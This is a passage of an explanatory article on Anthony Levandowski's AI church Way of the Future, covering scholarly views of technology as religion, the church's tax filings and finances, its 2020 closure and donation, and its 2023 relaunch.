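Cannon's case shows that sincere believers exist, but not how many there are. He is also an unusual example of a believer in a religion of technology, because he already had a religion when he came to it. Epstein also says that people in technology don't recognise their conversations as theology, since religion is a dirty word among them. That may be true, but it makes his thesis hard to test. If people who talk this way in earnest count as believers, and people who deny it count as unwitting believers, no one could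 be a counterexample.

Barbour finds Epstein's comparison between technology and religion useful at first, but "a little forced" as Epstein reaches for any likeness between the two. His account treats much of the religious talk as advertising. He notes that companies have long described products in divine language to sell them, and that defenders of capitalism presented it as a moral project well before Silicon Valley.

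In January 2026 Epstein told the New York Times, in an article by Bernstein available as *Could AI be the next Jesus?*, that AI companies want trillions of dollars in investment, and that religion can help people overcome doubts about building something enormous that may not serve their interests. The anthropologist Webb Keane added that crediting AI with divine powers strengthens the companies that sell it. Their explanation fits Levandowski's church less well, because it offered no product and sought no donations.

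### Worship without a church

Bernstein names the church, calling it "outlandish", but mainly to set it aside. The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought the excitement of worshipping together was central to religion, but people mostly talk to chatbots alone. Keane described the relationship as one in which the machine "is there for me, and it serves me", and doubted that it could deliver the hard truths of a prophet. Levandowski had imagined people serving a machine together, but the reverence that interested reporters by 2026 was private and directed at machines that served their users.

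In 2021 Axios suggested that the church might come to look like an early indicator of how AI could change people's view of the world. The church was early, but people who confide in a chatbot did not need Levandowski to suggest it, and Bernstein doesn't claim that they did.

The religion scholar Liz Bucar focuses on technology leaders rather than users. In *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, an essay for TIME, Bucar (2026) argues that these leaders' beliefs about the future are shaping how they develop AI behind closed doors. She calls such a belief an eschatology, the religious studies term for a view of where history is heading. People can have one without being religious. She introduces the idea through the politicians Zohran Mamdani and Stephen Miller rather than Levandowski's church. Each man's picture of the best future, she writes, implies what people are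 obliged to do now.

The reasoning still applies to Levandowski. He thought the Transition was certain, so he felt obliged to prepare people for it. Someone who thought the outcome was undecided could feel obliged to slow the same technology down. An executive with Levandowski's expectations could act on them without ever mentioning a god, so there is good reason to ask what such people expect, even if Epstein is wrong to call it religion.

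In September 2026 literal worship of AI returned to the news through a rumour that some engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, worship Claude. *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God* (Tangermann, 2026) took the rumour from a Spectator piece by Sean Thomas, who had qualified it with "if true". For comparison, Tangermann cited OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly commissioned wooden effigies of badly behaved AIs, rather than Levandowski. The next day Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Engineers Are 'Worshipping' Claude as a Digital God* (2026) repeated the story under a confident headline but described the reports as unverified.

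Repeating a rumour adds no evidence for it, and "worship" here could mean anything from prayer to excessive enthusiasm for a product. That May, Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026) that "building God" was a running joke at Bay Area parties and that nobody she had met meant it literally. She wrote this four months before the rumour spread, so it was not a denial, and she has an obvious interest in her employer's reputation. Her first-hand account, given under her own name, is still better evidence than a rumour.

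## Money, closure and the 2023 relaunch

In 2017 outsiders could not check whether the church was a tax shelter, because it had published no accounts. Its 2015 tax return, filed that October, listed only zeros, but later returns are more useful.

### The accounts

Siviq gives totals for three years:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2019 | $1 | $0 | $175,172 |
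| 2020 | $0 | $33,674 | $0 |

The money arrived some time after 2015. The church had it by 2017, and the balance barely moved from then until the closure.

The church's income for 2019 was one dollar. Short-term US government debt paid about 2 percent that year, so the church could have earned around $3,500 at almost no risk. Instead, its money seems to have sat in an account that paid next to nothing. The one-dollar total also means that nobody donated or paid to attend anything that year.

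Siviq's totals don't identify the original donor. The best guess is Levandowski, because he was rich and the church had told people they didn't need to give.

### A church that filed as a foundation

The church filed its yearly returns on Form 990-PF, the form for private foundations, which are charities that typically get their money from one donor or a handful. This is unusual because US tax law doesn't require churches to file yearly returns or apply for tax exemption, so most American churches never publish accounts through the IRS. If Levandowski had claimed the same treatment, the church's finances would probably not be public.

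Way of the Future's accountant filed its tax returns as a private foundation, while journalists were describing it as a church. Levandowski may not have been able to claim church status. A corporation doesn't become a church for federal tax purposes just because its state papers call it religious. The IRS looks for things like ordained ministers, regular services, an established place of worship and a regular congregation. Way of the Future had a one-page creed and very little else the IRS looks for. A religious charity that isn't a church, and can't show broad public support, counts as a private foundation by default. The church's advisers may instead have chosen the cautious option.

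Foundations have stricter rules than churches. The law bars most business dealings between a foundation and its founder, and taxes the foundation's investment income. A foundation must also publicly name its large donors, so the return for the year the money arrived should show who gave it.

A foundation of this kind must also pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year for charitable purposes. For Way of the Future that would have been about $8,700, and in 2019 it spent nothing. Nobody seems to have given the rule much attention, but foundations have until the end of the following year to make the payment, and three years of totals are not enough to tell whether the church broke the rule.

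### What the accounts imply about his motives

Of the three explanations that journalists offered in 2017, a prank, a tax dodge or a sincere faith, the tax dodge comes out worst.

If Levandowski had donated the whole $175,172 himself and deducted it at the top federal rate for 2017, 39.6 percent, he would have saved about $69,000 in federal tax and still been about $106,000 poorer. A donation made to save tax is profitable only if the money returns to the donor, perhaps as a salary or a loan. The church reported no spending in 2019, and by Levandowski's account it gave everything away when it closed. The $175,172 was also only about a seventh of one percent of what Google had paid him.

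Forgoing church status also suggests that the aim was not to hide money, because that status would have kept the accounts private and brought special protection from audits.

The accounts are weaker evidence against the theory that the church was a prank. Most people would not leave $175,172 unused for a joke, but a man as rich as Levandowski might hardly notice it.

The church's finances are only weak evidence that Levandowski was sincere. He had promised workshops, a scripture and money for research, and the church could easily have afforded the workshops, but he didn't spend its money on promoting the creed in 2019. He had a good excuse for neglecting the church that year, because a grand jury indicted him. Still, a founder who thought the fate of humanity depended on spreading an idea could have found some use for the money, though Levandowski may well have believed the creed.

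### Closing the church

The church began to close in June 2020, according to a California filing described by the Korean technology site TechRecipe. Axios, relying on state and federal records cited by TechCrunch, reported that the church legally ceased to exist at the end of that year. The public learned of the closure only when TechCrunch broke the story on 18 February 2021. DailyAI and Epstein both date the closure to 2021, the year the news came out.

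Trump pardoned Levandowski after the church had already closed, so the pardon can't explain the closure. The headline on Graziosi's article makes the two sound related by describing Levandowski as a former executive "pardoned by Trump" who was shutting his church.

Levandowski's legal troubles might explain why he closed the church. Epstein recounts that Google's $179 million claim against him forced him into bankruptcy. He filed in March 2020, and that June he was two months away from a prison sentence. These troubles gave him reasons to close a side project, but he is not known to have cited them, so this explanation remains a guess.

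Graziosi writes that Levandowski gave TechCrunch no explanation for closing the church but indicated that he had been considering it for some time. Robitzki writes that the Black Lives Matter movement had inspired him to do something with a more immediate impact. Both accounts could be true if he was already thinking of closing and the protests led him to decide. The dates fit, since the protests over the police killing of George Floyd began in the last days of May 2020 and the church started closing in June.

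The money went to the NAACP Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights law organisation that has been separate from the NAACP since 1957. Levandowski told TechCrunch that the fund was "doing really important work in criminal justice reform" and would put the money to good use.

Giving the money away was a decent thing to do, but Levandowski had less choice than the coverage implied. When a tax-exempt charity dissolves, its remaining assets must go to charitable or public purposes. The founder can't keep them, so he could only choose which cause would benefit.

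### The missing $141,498

The reported gift of $175,172 matches the church's balance at the end of 2019 to the dollar. Epstein gives it as "$172,000+", which may be a slip. A foundation would normally count such a gift as an expense for the year, but Siviq's summary of the 2020 return shows only $33,674 in expenses, so the other $141,498 went out some other way.

The difference could have an innocent explanation. Form 990-PF has a separate line for other decreases in a foundation's assets, and an accountant might have put most of the gift there. Siviq may also have the wrong figure, since it had not finished extracting the data from the 2020 return. Or the $33,674 might include fees for lawyers and accountants, so the fund would have received less than the amount in the headlines. Without the full return, the difference is unexplained.

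The news reports don't settle it either. Graziosi and Robitzki both relied on TechCrunch's report of the donation, so neither confirms it independently. The return should list the recipient and the amount, and the fund's own records could confirm them. The missing sum is the only thing in the known accounts that a suspicious reader might question, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

### Was it ever a religion people would join?

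Levandowski told TechCrunch that he still held the church's beliefs. R. Anthony Buck, writing for the European Academy of Religion and Society (EARS), thought that others probably did too, but doubted that a religion like this one could last. In *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past*, he writes that it lacked rituals, a community that met in person, moral rules for everyday life and any hope of eternity. Believers couldn't pray to a god that did not exist yet, so they could only help to build it and try to teach it good behaviour.

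Buck's list describes the church well but is weaker as an explanation of its failure. The church held no meetings, and there is no sign that Levandowski seriously tried to recruit anyone, so it would have stayed small whatever it taught. Buck writes of "adherents" who sought to bring about the AI god together, but reporters at the time could identify only one, Levandowski himself.

In May 2021, The Next Web's *The Church of AI is dead* said that Levandowski did not seem interested in reviving the church, but he announced a revival two and a half years later.

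### The relaunch

Levandowski announced the church's relaunch under its old name in November 2023 on *AI IRL*, a Bloomberg video series. By then ChatGPT had been out for a year and hundreds of millions of people had heard of it. Bloomberg's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* (2023), described the relaunch as a renewed attempt to create a religious movement around "the worship and understanding of artificial intelligence".

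Levandowski described the church's purpose mostly in terms of helping people understand AI. "How does a person in rural America relate to this?" he asked. He also asked what AI would mean for that person's job. He said the church would help such people follow what was happening and "shape the public discourse as to how we think technology should be built". Business Insider's *Former Google engineer and Trump pardonee Anthony Levandowski relaunches his AI church* (2023) took this to mean that he wanted more people to have a say in how society uses AI.

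The relaunched church invites people to influence how engineers build AI, whereas the 2017 church taught that machines would take charge whatever anyone did and that people should get on good terms with them. The two positions are compatible, because someone can think AI is inevitable and still want a say in what kind of AI it will be. But a public debate about how technology should serve people doesn't require a god, and a civic group or a lecture series could do most of what Levandowski described.

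Levandowski's description of the god had also changed. In 2017 he had imagined a ruler who might let people keep their rights, and had warned that people could end up as livestock. In 2023 he said that AI might "help us and guide us", which sounds more like an adviser. DailyAI quotes him as saying that AI could bring about what other religions call "Heaven on Earth", and explaining: "You'll have all this free time, entertainment is going to be amazing."

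Levandowski's promise of free time does answer Buck's complaint that the first church gave its followers nothing to hope for, but the answer is thin. Religious believers usually hope for more than leisure, such as an end to death or injustice. His question about rural jobs also makes the promise uncomfortable, because people who lose their work to AI will have plenty of free time. In the remarks these outlets quote, he doesn't say who would pay them.

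Levandowski kept one part of the church's old creed, the argument on its website that intelligence doesn't depend on biology. Firstpost's *His AI'ness* (2023) quotes him as saying that after four billion years of organic life, "we're going to have inorganic life forms". Calling the machines alive is a stronger claim, and he gave no test for when a program would count as a life form.

Slashdot's readers were mostly scornful, and one wondered where the collection plate money would go. That concern seems misplaced, since the first church's accounts show that it took in one dollar in 2019.

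### "A couple thousand people"

When he relaunched the church, Levandowski claimed that it already had "a couple thousand people" coming together to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI. Bloomberg attributed the number to him, and none of the outlets that repeated it offered a membership list, a meeting place or an interview with a member.

Later accounts were more definite about the couple thousand people. Firstpost wrote that the church "now boasts a membership" of that size. In December, Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a note in a newsletter on contemporary religion, cited a report by another outlet, TS2, that the revived group had already drawn that many. Epstein later wrote that they were joining Levandowski in "a kind of worship". All of these accounts appear to go back to one interview, whose wording could have referred to anything from a congregation to a mailing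 list.

There are reasons to doubt that the church had two thousand active members. The first church doesn't appear to have held regular meetings, and it had been closed for almost three years before the relaunch. Two thousand active members would be a large congregation by American standards, and it's hard to see how one could form without a single member talking about it online or to a reporter. It's easy to believe that a couple of thousand people had signed up for something or written to Levandowski after ChatGPT came out.

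### Since 2023

As of December 2026, the revived church is not known to have held a meeting, published anything or made a statement since the announcement and the coverage that followed. There are also no known reports of a new corporation or tax filing.

The missing paperwork proves little. The old corporation had dissolved, so Levandowski would probably have needed a new one to collect tax-deductible gifts, but a group of believers can meet without incorporating. The new group wouldn't have to file yearly returns if the IRS accepted it as a church. A new corporation could also be listed in a state register without anyone having noticed, as the first one was for two years.

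The relaunch probably never got much further than the interview, and the church's public silence is the stronger evidence of this. Levandowski said in 2023 that the church would help ordinary people take part in the debate about AI. That debate has since become enormous, and the church can't shape it without speaking publicly.

At the time of the relaunch, Levandowski was running Pollen Mobile, a decentralised mobile phone network, and had also co-founded Pronto, which automates trucks and other heavy vehicles. Popa (2026) reports in *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski* that Atoms, the new company of Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick, bought Pronto in March 2026. That September the Financial Times reported that Levandowski was leading work on robotaxis at Atoms, while Atoms said it had no plans to enter that market. A demanding job doesn't rule out running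 a church as well, since he was a Google engineer when he founded the first one.
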